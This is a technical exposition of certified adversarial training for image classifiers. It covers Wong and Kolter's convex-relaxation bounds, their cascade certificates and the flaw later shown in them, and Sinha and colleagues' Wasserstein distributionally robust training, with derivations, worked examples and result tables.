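$$\max_{\|\Delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x+\Delta),y\big)\;\le\;\log\Big(1+\sum_{r}e^{-J_r}\Big).$$

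Wong and Kolter call the right-hand side the robust loss. They train the network by minimising the sum of this loss over the training examples with ordinary gradient descent. The same substitution works for other losses that depend only on differences between scores and rise as margins fall. With the zero-one loss, which counts mistakes, it gives the certified error.

The robust loss can overstate the true worst case even if every $J_r$ is exact. It combines the worst margin for each rival, but the attacker must pick one perturbation. The perturbation that makes a 4 look most like a 9 is probably not the one that makes it look most like a 1. With only one rival, any excess comes from the relaxation. For example, network (b) above, with $b=1.5$, has a margin of 1.5 everywhere and a bound of 1, so its true worst-case loss is 0.20 and its robust loss is 0.31.

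A robust loss below $\log 2\approx0.69$ certifies an example, because the exponentials then add up to less than 1 and every $J_r$ must be positive. Lowering the loss on the training set therefore produces proofs for the training examples. The experiments below measure how many test examples are also certified.

### Gradients through l and u

The weights affect $J$ directly, through the backward pass, and indirectly, through the ranges $l$ and $u$ of the hidden units, which set the slopes and the size of the triangles. Wong and Kolter differentiate through both paths. Training can then improve the bound by raising the margin, by making the output less sensitive to the pixels, or by changing the hidden units so that the relaxation is tighter.

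The formula for the triangle's height suggests how the last of these works. An unstable unit has slack $h=u|l|/(u+|l|)$, and

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial |l|}=\Big(\frac{u}{u+|l|}\Big)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial h}{\partial u}=\Big(\frac{|l|}{u+|l|}\Big)^2.$$

For a unit with $l=-0.1$ and $u=1$, these derivatives are about 0.83 and 0.008, so moving the lower end towards zero reduces the slack a hundred times as fast as moving the upper end by the same amount. Other things being equal, the gradient is larger for whichever end is nearer zero. Once that end reaches zero, the unit is stable and has no slack.

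With some random starting weights, the MNIST classifier got stuck when trained at ε = 0.1 from the beginning. Wong and Kolter instead started at ε = 0.05 and raised it in equal steps to 0.1 over the first 50 of 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). With this schedule, every run they had seen fail converged. A smaller ε leaves fewer units unstable, so the early gradients come from a tighter bound. For a dataset of photographed house numbers, they started at a tenth of the final ε.

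### Few unstable units, and many zero weights

After robust training on MNIST, Wong and Kolter counted how many units were always off, always on or unstable for each training image. Unstable units were a small minority in all three hidden layers. The last hidden layer had hardly any, and about 90% of its units were always off.

Tjeng and colleagues checked the same network on test images with their exact solver. On average, at most 121 of its 4,804 ReLUs were unstable at ε = 0.1, compared with 546 in a network of the same design trained against PGD. The count is only a rough guide to tightness. *Improving the Tightness of Convex Relaxation Bounds for Training Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2020) shows that the relaxation can be exact even when unstable ReLUs remain, and network (a) above is an example.

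Most weights in the convolutional filters, the small grids of weights that the network slides across the image, also became zero, and some filters were zero throughout. Wong and Kolter attribute this sparsity to the term $\epsilon\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$ in $J$, which acts as an ℓ1 penalty. Statisticians often add such a penalty to a model because it sets weak coefficients to exactly zero.

### The first experiments

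Wong and Kolter tested the method on four datasets. For MNIST, they used a network with two convolutional layers of 16 and 32 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 100 units and an output layer. They used the same design for Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing in the MNIST format, and for SVHN, which has pictures of house numbers. For human activity recognition (HAR), a dataset recorded with smartphones, they used a network with one hidden layer of 500 units.

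| Dataset | ε | Training | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | robust | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | ordinary | 9.36% | 81.85% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | robust | 21.73% | 31.63% | 34.53% |
| HAR | 0.05 | ordinary | 4.95% | 63.82% | 81.56% |
| HAR | 0.05 | robust | 7.80% | 21.52% | 21.90% |
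| SVHN | 0.01 | ordinary | 16.01% | 83.43% | 100% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | robust | 20.38% | 33.74% | 40.67% |

(For SVHN, the paper's text gives 42.09% certified error and 34.52% under PGD, and does not explain the difference from its own table.)

On every dataset, the robust network's error under any attack is guaranteed to be over 40 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's measured error under PGD. Robust training also increases the error on unperturbed inputs, slightly on MNIST but to more than double on Fashion-MNIST. Wong and Kolter saw no overfitting on Fashion-MNIST and suspected that the network was too small for the task. They suspected the same for SVHN, where the radius is only a tenth as large.

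They also computed the largest radius at which each MNIST test image can be certified. For correctly classified images, this was around 0.007 after ordinary training and around 0.1, the training radius, after robust training. The increase reflects both greater robustness and a much tighter bound on the robustly trained network.

Activity recognition gave them a way to test whether the bound stays tight at larger radii. They trained a separate network for each ε and compared its certified error with its error under the one-step fast gradient sign attack:

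| ε | Error without attack | Error under one-step attack | Certified error | Gap between the last two, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9.20% | 22.20% | 22.80% | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 15.74% | 36.62% | 37.09% | 0.47 |
| 0.25 | 47.66% | 64.24% | 64.47% | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 47.08% | 67.32% | 67.86% | 0.54 |
| 1 | 81.80% | 81.80% | 81.80% | 0.00 |

The true worst-case error lies in that gap, which does not appear to widen as ε grows. But the bound can be tight even when the classifier is poor. At ε = 1 the three error rates are identical, as they would be if the network gave every input the same answer, because no attack could then change its output. These networks also have only one hidden layer, so the ranges $l$ and $u$ are exact. The MNIST networks in the first section have three hidden layers, and their gap between PGD and the certificate grew from under two points at ε = 0.1 to 23 points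 at ε = 0.4, even though a separate network was trained for each radius.

Training the MNIST classifier took about five hours on one graphics card and required between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary training. Wong and Kolter called the exact calculation "completely infeasible" for images as large as those in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

### Dual layers and random projections

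Wong and colleagues set out later in 2018 to make the method work on bigger networks. One obstacle was the derivation, which assumed that each layer feeds only the next. Many modern image classifiers are residual networks, in which a "skip connection" also adds a layer's values to those of a later layer. Wong and colleagues derived a separate dual for each kind of operation, so that software can assemble the dual of a whole network from these parts. Linear layers and ReLUs keep the duals derived above, and a skip connection stays in place but runs backwards. If layer $j$ feeds layer $j+1$ through weights $W_j$ and also skips ahead to layer $i$, its dual vector is the sum of what comes back along the two paths:

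$$\nu_j=W_j^\top\nu_{j+1}+\nu_i.$$

Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values, fits the scheme if one treats the scale and shift as fixed. In practice it helped training converge but made the bound worse, because it centres the values around zero, where ReLUs are unstable.

The greater obstacle was the number of vectors that the exact method sends through the network to find $l$ and $u$: one per pixel for the norms $\|\hat\nu_1\|_1$, and one per unstable unit for the slack terms. Wong and colleagues estimate both quantities with random numbers from the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. Suppose $C_1,\dots,C_n$ are independent standard Cauchy numbers. Then the weighted sum $v_1C_1+\dots+v_nC_n$ has the same distribution as a single Cauchy number multiplied by $\|v\|_1$. For $v=(3,-1)$, for example, $3C_1-C_2$ is distributed like $4C$. The median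 size of a standard Cauchy number is 1, so the median size of the weighted sum is exactly the norm. The estimate works as follows:

1. Draw $r$ random vectors with one Cauchy entry per pixel.
2. Send them through the dual network. This is possible because the fixed choice of α makes the dual network linear.
3. For each hidden unit, take the median of the $r$ absolute values that arrive there.

The slack terms need only a small change. Since $[a]_+=(|a|+a)/2$, and $l$ is negative for an unstable unit,

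$$\sum_j l_j[\nu_j]_+=\tfrac12\Big(-\sum_j|l_j\nu_j|+\sum_j l_j\nu_j\Big).$$

The first sum on the right is another ℓ1 norm, so it can be estimated the same way, and computing the second requires one extra vector. With $r$ fixed, the computation grows linearly with the number of hidden units instead of quadratically. In a test on a single convolutional layer, the exact method ran out of memory at about 50,000 hidden units, while the estimate handled 4.2 million in under a second.

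If an estimated norm is too small, the resulting "bound" is not guaranteed to hold. Wong and colleagues accept this during training, where the loss only has to provide a useful gradient, and compute the exact bound at test time, when it takes less memory because no gradients are stored. For networks too large even for this, they derive a bound that holds with any chosen probability below 1. Using random projections in training did not seem to increase the certified error much. On the small MNIST network, it was 4.48% with the exact bound and 4.99% with 50 projections.

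The results for single networks at ℓ∞ radii were:

| Dataset | ε | Network | Hidden units | Error without attack | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | small | 4,804 | 1.37% | 4.99% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | large | 28,064 | 1.08% | 3.67% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | small | 4,804 | 14.87% | 43.10% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | large | 28,064 | 12.61% | 45.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | small | 6,244 | 38.91% | 52.75% |
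| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | large | 62,464 | 31.28% | 46.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | residual | 107,496 | 31.72% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | small | 6,244 | 72.24% | 79.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | large | 62,464 | 80.56% | 83.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | residual | 107,496 | 71.33% | 78.22% |

In 2018 these were large advances. The previous best certified error on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 80%. The residual network took about 28 minutes per epoch, or 28 hours for 60 epochs, which was slow but feasible on a problem the exact method could not handle. The figures are now of historical interest, since by 2019 a method based partly on intervals had reduced the certified error on MNIST at ε = 0.3 to 7.02%. Even in 2018, the certificates at 8/255 were weak compared with the 53% error of PGD training under the attacks then known.

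### Over-regularisation

At the larger radii in the table, the large network does worse than the small one, although extra capacity ought to make training easier. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the large network has almost six times as many hidden units but a higher certified error. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it has ten times as many and does worse even without an attack.

Wong and colleagues blame the bound itself. In a network with one hidden layer, they point out, the robust loss penalises

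$$\epsilon\|\nu_1\|_1=\epsilon\|W_1D_1W_2\|_1,$$

where $D_1$ holds the slopes of the hidden units and $\nu_1$ is the vector written $\hat\nu_1$ above. This acts as a regulariser, a penalty that keeps weights small, and its strength is ε. Even their large networks ended up with many filters at exactly zero, so much of the capacity went unused.

Some of this shrinkage is justified. A linear classifier with weights $w$ has a worst-case margin of exactly $w^\top x+b-\epsilon\|w\|_1$. The attacker can cancel any pixel pattern weaker than ε, so a robust classifier should give such patterns no weight. The bound over-regularises only if it shrinks the weights more than the attacker's real power warrants, and the formula alone does not show that it does.

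Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) provide better evidence in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*. They trained a small MNIST network with Wong and colleagues' method, raising ε steadily from 0 to 0.3, and tracked the size of the weights in the second convolutional layer. The weights did not grow, and from about ε = 0.2 they shrank while the certified error climbed. Under Zhang and colleagues' own method, which computes the ranges of the hidden units with interval arithmetic, the weights kept growing and the certified error did not rise much. The attacker was the same in both runs, so the shrinkage must come at least partly from the bound. Zhang and colleagues call over-regularisation a conjecture.

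De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, connect the problem to unstable units. If the outer set is much larger than the true one, it may cross the best possible decision boundary, and the loss then penalises a correct classifier. In their experiments with ℓ2 balls, a larger ε came with more unstable units during training and a wider accuracy gap between polytope training and adversarial training, both with and without an attack. The gap persisted on a synthetic problem with ten dimensions and 500 examples, so a shortage of data is an unlikely cause. They could not vary the number of unstable units with everything else fixed, so the causal link remains unproven. Polytope training did well at small radii. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it beat the other convex relaxations they tested, though not adversarial training.

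At larger ℓ∞ radii, training with looser interval bounds has often produced better networks than training with tighter relaxations. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) calls this "the paradox of certified training".

### Cascades and their faulty certificate

Wong and colleagues' own remedy was a cascade, a sequence of networks trained one after another. They train one network robustly, remove the training examples it can certify, train the next network on the rest, and repeat this several times. A new input goes to each network in turn until one can certify its own prediction, which becomes the answer. Heavy regularisation should matter less because no single network has to handle every example.

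On CIFAR-10, the residual cascade lowered the reported certified error from 46.1% to 36.4% at ε = 2/255, and from 78.2% to 71.0% at ε = 8/255. The best MNIST cascade at ε = 0.1 reached a certified error of 3.1%. Error without an attack usually rose, for instance from 31.7% to 35.9% for the residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255.

These cascade figures are not valid bounds. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a cascade can certify an input and still change its answer inside the ball. Suppose the first network cannot certify $x$, but the second certifies it as a cat. At a nearby point $x'$, the first network may certify its own prediction, "dog", and the cascade then answers "dog". Each certificate is correct for its own network, but neither guarantees that the same network decides the cascade's answer at both points.

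The flaw also occurs in the other direction. If the first network certifies $x$, its prediction is the same at $x'$, but it may fail to certify $x'$ because the ball around $x'$ extends beyond the ball around $x$. The decision then passes to a later network, which was not trained on examples like this one.

Mangal and colleagues built an attack on this flaw and ran it on the cascades that Wong and colleagues had released. Expressed as error rates, some of their results are:

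| Dataset and ε | Network design | Certified error, best single network | Error bound claimed for cascade | Cascade error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | small | 5.06% | 3.93% | 82.49% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | small | 43.79% | 34.59% | 92.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | large | 47.35% | 35.13% | 41.85% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | small | 79.42% | 71.68% | 76.21% |

On MNIST, the cascade is far worse than one of its member networks. On CIFAR-10 the damage is smaller, and the cascades may even be more robust than the best single network, though a stronger attack could change that. The residual cascade behind the 36.4% figure was not tested because the release contained only one of its networks, but its certificate has the same flaw.

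Mangal and colleagues also give a sound way to combine networks by weighted vote, though they found it hard to improve on single networks this way with realistic data. The ensemble certifies its answer only if the certified votes for it outweigh the certified votes for any rival plus all the uncertified votes, which an attacker might be able to switch. The single-network certificates do not depend on the cascade, so 46.1% and 78.2% remain the method's valid CIFAR-10 results from 2018.

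## Distributionally robust training with a Wasserstein penalty

Wong and Kolter's bound applies to one labelled image at a time and allows the attacker the same radius ε around each. Sinha and colleagues instead limit the average size of the changes across the whole data distribution, so the attacker can move some examples a long way and leave others alone. The defender wants a low expected loss under the worst such shift.

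This is a problem in distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the study of decisions that must perform well under every distribution in a given set. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann trace the field to Herbert Scarf, who asked in 1958 how much stock a seller should order knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so later researchers turned to sets of distributions close to the observed data.

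The choice of distance determines whether a neighbourhood of the training set can include adversarial images. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two distributions differ, compares the probabilities they give to the same outcomes, so a Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of a finite training set contains only reweighted versions of the same images. Adversarial images are new, so they can't appear in it. The Wasserstein distance measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other, so a Wasserstein neighbourhood also includes images outside the training set.

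### Transport cost and the Wasserstein distance

Let $z=(x,y)$ be a labelled example, and let $c(z,z_0)$ be the cost of changing $z_0$ into $z$, which is zero if nothing changes. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, describe this as the cost of transporting one unit of probability mass. Turning a distribution $Q$ into another distribution $P$ takes a transport plan, which specifies how much of the mass at each starting point goes to each destination. Mathematically, a plan is a coupling: a joint distribution $M$ of pairs $(Z,Z')$ in which $Z$ on its own has distribution $P$ and $Z'$ on its own has distribution $Q$. If $\Pi(P,Q)$ is the set of all couplings, the Wasserstein distance is the average cost of the cheapest one:

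$$W_c(P,Q)=\inf_{M\in\Pi(P,Q)}\mathbb E_M\big[c(Z,Z')\big].$$

Suppose that $Q$ puts half its mass at 1 and half at 3, that $P$ puts half at 2 and half at 4, and that the cost is the squared distance. Moving 1 to 2 and 3 to 4 costs 1 on average, while moving 1 to 4 and 3 to 2 costs 5. Any mixture of the two plans costs between 1 and 5, so the Wasserstein distance is 1. Because the cost is squared, the budget is also in squared units, and we compare its square root with a radius.

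For images, Sinha and colleagues use the cost

$$c\big((x,y),(x_0,y_0)\big)=\|x-x_0\|_2^2+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\ne y_0\}.$$

The infinite term stops the adversary from changing labels. An infinite cost for changes outside one region of the image could also model an attacker who can only put a sticker on an object.

Let $\ell(\theta;z)$ be the loss of a network with weights $\theta$, and $P_0$ the data distribution. The worst-case expected loss within a Wasserstein budget ρ is

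$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P\big[\ell(\theta;Z)\big].$$

### From a search over distributions to one perturbation per example

A direct search over all distributions near $P_0$ has infinitely many dimensions. A duality theorem reduces it to a choice of one number γ and a separate search for each example. For a continuous loss, a continuous cost and any ρ > 0,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb E_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]\Big\},\qquad
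\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)\big\}.$$

Sinha and colleagues call $\phi_\gamma$ the robust surrogate. The adversary may move an example anywhere, and $\phi_\gamma$ is the highest value it can reach for the resulting loss minus the multiplier γ times the transport cost of the move.

It is easy to show that the right-hand side is an upper bound. Take any plan with an average cost of at most ρ, and let $Z_0$ be the original example and $Z$ its new position. Then for every γ ≥ 0,

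$$\mathbb E[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\mathbb E[\ell(\theta;Z)]+\gamma\big(\rho-\mathbb E[c(Z,Z_0)]\big)\;=\;\gamma\rho+\mathbb E\big[\ell(\theta;Z)-\gamma c(Z,Z_0)\big]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\mathbb E[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z_0)].$$

The first inequality holds because the plan stays within budget, so the added term is not negative. The second holds because no way of moving an example can do better than the best move. As with the multipliers in Wong and Kolter's dual problem, any γ gives a valid bound, and a poor choice only loosens the bound.

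The harder part is to show that the best γ leaves no gap. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, do this with a one-variable argument. Let $V(\rho)$ be the worst-case loss at budget ρ. It never falls as ρ grows, and it is concave, so each further unit of budget adds at most as much loss as the one before. It is concave because the adversary can mix two plans. If it applies one plan to half of the mass at every point and the other plan to the rest, it uses the average of the two plans' budgets and causes the average of their losses.

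A concave curve lies on or below each of its tangents. The tangent with slope γ meets the vertical axis at height $\sup_r\{V(r)-\gamma r\}$, so the curve's value at ρ is the minimum over γ of γρ plus this height. The height is also the most an adversary can achieve when its total transport cost is unlimited but penalized at γ per unit. Without a shared limit, the adversary can choose the best perturbation for each example separately, and the average result is $\mathbb E[\phi_\gamma]$.

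This last step needs no further conditions for a finite training set, but it needs a measurability condition for general distributions. Zhang and colleagues show that the formula holds for all budgets exactly when that condition holds. Several earlier proofs assumed a finite sample and a piecewise concave loss, but Blanchet and Murthy's version, which Sinha and colleagues cite, assumes neither.

Blanchet and Murthy also show that a worst-case transport plan, if one exists, sends each example to a point that attains the supremum in $\phi_\gamma$. The plan uses the whole budget if the best γ is positive. If the best γ is zero, the budget is large enough to move all the mass to the inputs with the highest loss.

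### Choosing the price instead of the budget

For a given ρ, the best γ depends on the network's weights, which change at every step of training. Sinha and colleagues regard the problem with an arbitrary fixed ρ as intractable for deep networks. They choose γ in advance and minimise the average surrogate over the $n$ training examples:

$$\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i).$$

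The term γρ drops out because it does not depend on the weights. A high price means a weak adversary, which makes small moves. Let $T_\gamma(\theta;z_i)$ be the worst perturbation of example $i$. The budget that the adversary actually uses is then

$$\hat\rho=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n c\big(T_\gamma(\theta;z_i),z_i\big).$$

At the budget $\hat\rho$, the bound is exact. $\gamma\hat\rho$ plus the average surrogate equals the average loss at the perturbed examples, and no distribution within $\hat\rho$ of the training set has a higher expected loss. At any other $\rho$, $\gamma\rho$ plus the average surrogate is still an upper bound, but it may be loose. A bound on the population loss needs a further term for sampling error.

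The drawback is that the user cannot set the budget directly. Bai, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* that a fixed multiplier may be optimal for some budget, but is not guaranteed to be even near-optimal for a budget chosen beforehand.

### Why smoothness makes the worst case computable

The duality formula is useful only if someone can compute $\phi_\gamma$. If gradient ascent stops at a local peak, it returns a value that is too low, and the resulting "upper bound" may not be one. Sinha and colleagues rule this out with two conditions. The gradient of the loss must be L-Lipschitz in the input, which means that between any two inputs it changes by at most $L$ times the distance between them. The cost must be 1-strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at least as fast as $\tfrac12\|z\|_2^2$. For any two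 points $z$ and $z'$, these conditions give

$$
\begin{aligned}
\ell(z')&\le\ell(z)+\nabla\ell(z)^\top(z'-z)+\tfrac L2\|z'-z\|_2^2,\\
c(z',z_0)&\ge c(z,z_0)+\nabla c(z,z_0)^\top(z'-z)+\tfrac12\|z'-z\|_2^2.
\end{aligned}
$$

Let $g(z)=\ell(z)-\gamma c(z,z_0)$ be the function that the adversary maximises. Subtracting γ times the second line from the first gives

$$g(z')\le g(z)+\nabla g(z)^\top(z'-z)-\frac{\gamma-L}{2}\|z'-z\|_2^2.$$

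If γ > L, the penalty curves down faster than the loss can curve up, so the last term is a downward parabola and $g$ is strongly concave. The inequality then implies that any point where the gradient is zero is higher than every other point, so $g$ has only one peak, even though the loss alone may have many. Gradient ascent with a suitable step size approaches this peak at a linear rate, meaning that the remaining error shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

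The same condition restricts the method to small budgets. Deep networks can have a sharply curved loss, which requires a higher γ. A higher γ makes the perturbations smaller, so the guarantee then holds only against a weak adversary.

### Two data points worked by hand

Take the loss $z^2/2$, the cost $(z-z_0)^2$, the price γ = 2, and a dataset with two points, 1 and 3. There are no weights to train, so only the adversary's problem remains. For each $z_0$, it maximises

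$$\frac{z^2}{2}-2(z-z_0)^2.$$

Setting the derivative $z-4(z-z_0)$ to zero gives $z=\tfrac43z_0$.

| Data point | Moves to | Cost of move | Loss before | Loss after | Surrogate $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/3 | 1/9 | 1/2 | 8/9 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 9/2 | 8 | 6 |
| Average | | 5/9 | 5/2 | 40/9 | 10/3 |

The adversary uses nine times as much of its budget on the point 3 as on the point 1, because the loss is steeper there. The total budget used is ρ = 5/9. The bound is γρ + 10/3 = 10/9 + 10/3 = 40/9, or about 4.44, which equals the average loss at the moved points, as expected from the theory. No distribution within 5/9 of the data has an expected loss above this bound. The average loss on the clean data is 2.5.

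Other values of γ also give valid but looser bounds at ρ = 5/9, about 5.56 for γ = 1 and 4.67 for γ = 3. Gradient ascent converges quickly. Starting from 3 with a step size of 0.2, it moves to 3.6, 3.84 and 3.936, covering 60% of the remaining distance to 4 at each step.

For any γ above ½, each point moves to $2\gamma z_0/(2\gamma-1)$, and the budget used is $5/(2\gamma-1)^2$. Both grow without limit as γ falls towards ½. At γ = ½ the squared terms cancel, and the adversary's objective is the straight line $z_0z-z_0^2/2$, which has no maximum. Below ½ the objective curves upwards. The supremum is infinite in both cases, so the bound gives no guarantee.

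Blanchet and Murthy show more generally that if the loss grows faster than the transport cost, the worst-case loss is infinite at every positive budget. For example, with a loss of $z^4$ and a squared transport cost, the penalized loss is unbounded however large the penalty coefficient is.

The gradient of this loss is $z$, so L = 1, but the threshold for γ is ½ because the cost $(z-z_0)^2$ is 2-strongly convex. Subtracting γ times this cost lowers the second derivative of the objective by 2γ, which makes the threshold L/2. The theory of Sinha and colleagues assumes a 1-strongly convex cost, such as $\tfrac12(z-z_0)^2$, for which the threshold is L. Their experiments use the plain squared distance, for which γ > L is sufficient but stricter than necessary.

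For small budgets there is a simpler description of what the adversary does. With a squared Euclidean cost and a smooth loss, a theorem in the survey by Kuhn and colleagues gives

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb E_P[\ell(Z)]\;\approx\;\mathbb E_{P_0}[\ell(Z)]+\sqrt\rho\,\Big(\mathbb E_{P_0}\|\nabla\ell(Z)\|_2^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

In the example, the gradient is $z$ and its mean square is 5, so the approximation is 2.5 + 5/3, or about 4.17, compared with the exact value of 4.44. To first order, training against a Wasserstein adversary amounts to penalising large gradients of the loss with respect to the input.

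### The WRM algorithm

Sinha and colleagues call their training method WRM. (They do not explain the abbreviation, as the survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) remarks.) It works as follows:

1. Draw a training example $z^t$.
2. Starting from $z^t$, run gradient ascent on $\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma c(z,z^t)$ until the value is within a tolerance τ of the maximum. Call the result $\hat z^t$.
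3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at $\hat z^t$, and take an ordinary training step.
4. Repeat with the next example.

WRM closely resembles training against PGD, but it limits the perturbation with a penalty instead of projecting the image back into a ball. The penalty pulls the image towards the original more strongly the further it moves. Each example therefore moves until the penalty for going further would exceed the gain in loss, with no common radius. In Sinha and colleagues' implementation, WRM took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, which is about the same as other adversarial training and far less than the exact version of the polytope method.

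The third step treats $\hat z^t$ as fixed, although the worst perturbation changes when the weights do. This is legitimate because a small shift away from a peak does not change the height to first order. If $z^\star$ is the exact maximiser, then

$$\nabla_\theta\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\nabla_\theta\ell(\theta;z^\star).$$

Strong concavity also guarantees a single maximiser that moves smoothly with the weights. Without it, the objective could have two equally high peaks, and a small change in the weights could make the maximiser jump from one to the other.

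### What the convergence theorem promises

Let $F(\theta)$ be the expected surrogate. Assume that the gradients of the loss with respect to the input and the weights are Lipschitz in both. Write $L_{\theta\theta}$ for the constant of the weight gradient as the weights change, $L_{\theta z}$ for the same gradient as the input changes, and $L_{z\theta}$ for the input gradient as the weights change. For γ > L and a suitable constant step size, Sinha and colleagues prove that after $T$ steps

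$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\mathbb E\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|_2^2\;\le\;\sigma\sqrt{\frac{8L_\phi\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta z}^2}{\gamma-L}\,\tau,\qquad L_\phi=L_{\theta\theta}+\frac{L_{\theta z}L_{z\theta}}{\gamma-L}.$$

Here σ² bounds the variance of the gradients from single examples, and Δ bounds how far $F$ starts above its lowest value. The first term shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$, the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on smooth non-convex problems. The second term comes from stopping the inner search early, and it does not shrink with more training steps. Both terms grow without bound as γ approaches L.

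A small gradient of $F$ means that training has reached a point where $F$ is nearly flat, which need not be the global minimum. The method approaches the global minimum only if the loss is convex in the weights, which it generally isn't for neural networks. The certificate does not depend on reaching that minimum, because the duality bound holds for any weights, provided that the search for each worst perturbation succeeds.

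PGD training has no comparable theorem because its inner problem is generally not concave. Sinha and colleagues note that it is unclear whether it converges.

### ReLU units, ℓ∞ costs and error rates

The theory does not cover ReLU networks, for which Wong and Kolter designed their method. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so no finite L bounds how fast the gradient changes. Gradient ascent can then miss the maximum. For example, let the loss be $\mathrm{relu}(z)$, the cost $(z-z_0)^2$, γ = 1 and $z_0=-0.1$. The gradients of the loss and the penalty are both zero at the starting point $z_0$, so gradient ascent never moves and returns a surrogate value of 0. The true maximum is 0.15, at $z=0.4$, where the loss is 0.4 and the penalty is 0.25.

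For any γ, the search fails in the same way from every starting point between $-1/(4\gamma)$ and 0, so raising γ narrows this range but never eliminates it.

Sinha and colleagues therefore recommend smooth units such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which equals $z$ for positive inputs and $e^z-1$ for negative ones. Its slope changes continuously. In the same example, an ELU has a slope of about 0.9 at −0.1, so gradient ascent moves immediately. The whole objective is also concave, and the search reaches $z=0.4$, the point the ReLU search missed.

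With an ℓ∞ cost, raising γ can't make the objective concave. The squared ℓ∞ norm depends only on the pixel that has changed most, so if one pixel has changed by 0.2, the adversary can change all the others by up to 0.2 without increasing the penalty. The penalty has no curvature in those directions. Sinha and colleagues propose a heuristic for this case, though the convergence theorem does not apply to it. The heuristic alternates a gradient step on the loss with a step that caps every pixel's change at a common limit, which it finds by sorting the changes.

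Nor does the theory cover the error rate itself, because the zero-one loss jumps at the decision boundary. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, point out that Sinha and colleagues' scheme requires a smooth loss. The duality formula still holds. If $d(z_0)$ is the lowest cost of a change that leads to a mistake, the surrogate is

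$$\phi_\gamma(z_0)=\max\{0,\,1-\gamma d(z_0)\}.$$

The adversary attacks only the examples that it can get misclassified by moving them a distance of at most $1/\gamma$. For a linear classifier, $d$ has a simple formula, and Ho-Nguyen and Wright train on the resulting objective directly. The objective is not convex, but standard descent methods seemed to find the global minimum in their tests. For a deep network, computing $d$ means finding the nearest adversarial example, which is the same hard problem as before.

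### Synthetic data: ELU against ReLU

Sinha and colleagues first used points in the plane, drawn from a normal distribution and labelled by whether they lie inside or outside a circle of radius √2. To separate the classes, they removed all points between about 1.09 and 1.84 from the centre. They trained small networks, with hidden layers of four and two units, using either ordinary training, the one-step fast gradient method, or WRM with γ = 2. For a fair comparison, they set the fast gradient radius to $\sqrt{\hat\rho}$, the square root of the WRM adversary's budget.

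About 70% of the points belong to the inner class, so a robust boundary should lie further out, where it protects the larger group. WRM pushed the boundary further out than the other methods, with both ELUs and ReLUs. With ELUs, for which γ = 2 makes the inner problem strongly concave over the training data, the boundary was symmetric around the centre. With ReLUs it was still lopsided, as were the boundaries from the other two methods. The bound for the ELU network almost matched the worst-case loss on test data close to $\hat\rho$, if the sampling-error term is left out.

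### MNIST at a small budget

The MNIST classifier had three convolutional layers with ELUs, followed by a fully connected layer. Sinha and colleagues set γ to about 0.37, which is 0.04 times the average Euclidean norm of an image (9.21). They compared WRM with ordinary training, the fast gradient method, an iterated version of it, and PGD training. All the adversarial methods trained against ℓ2 perturbations of matching size, and the iterative ones used 15 steps.

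Every network classified at least 99% of unperturbed test images correctly, so robust training at this budget reduced accuracy on these images little. Under PGD attacks, all four adversarial methods had lower error than ordinary training, and WRM had the lowest. This held for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, although WRM used only the Euclidean cost in training.

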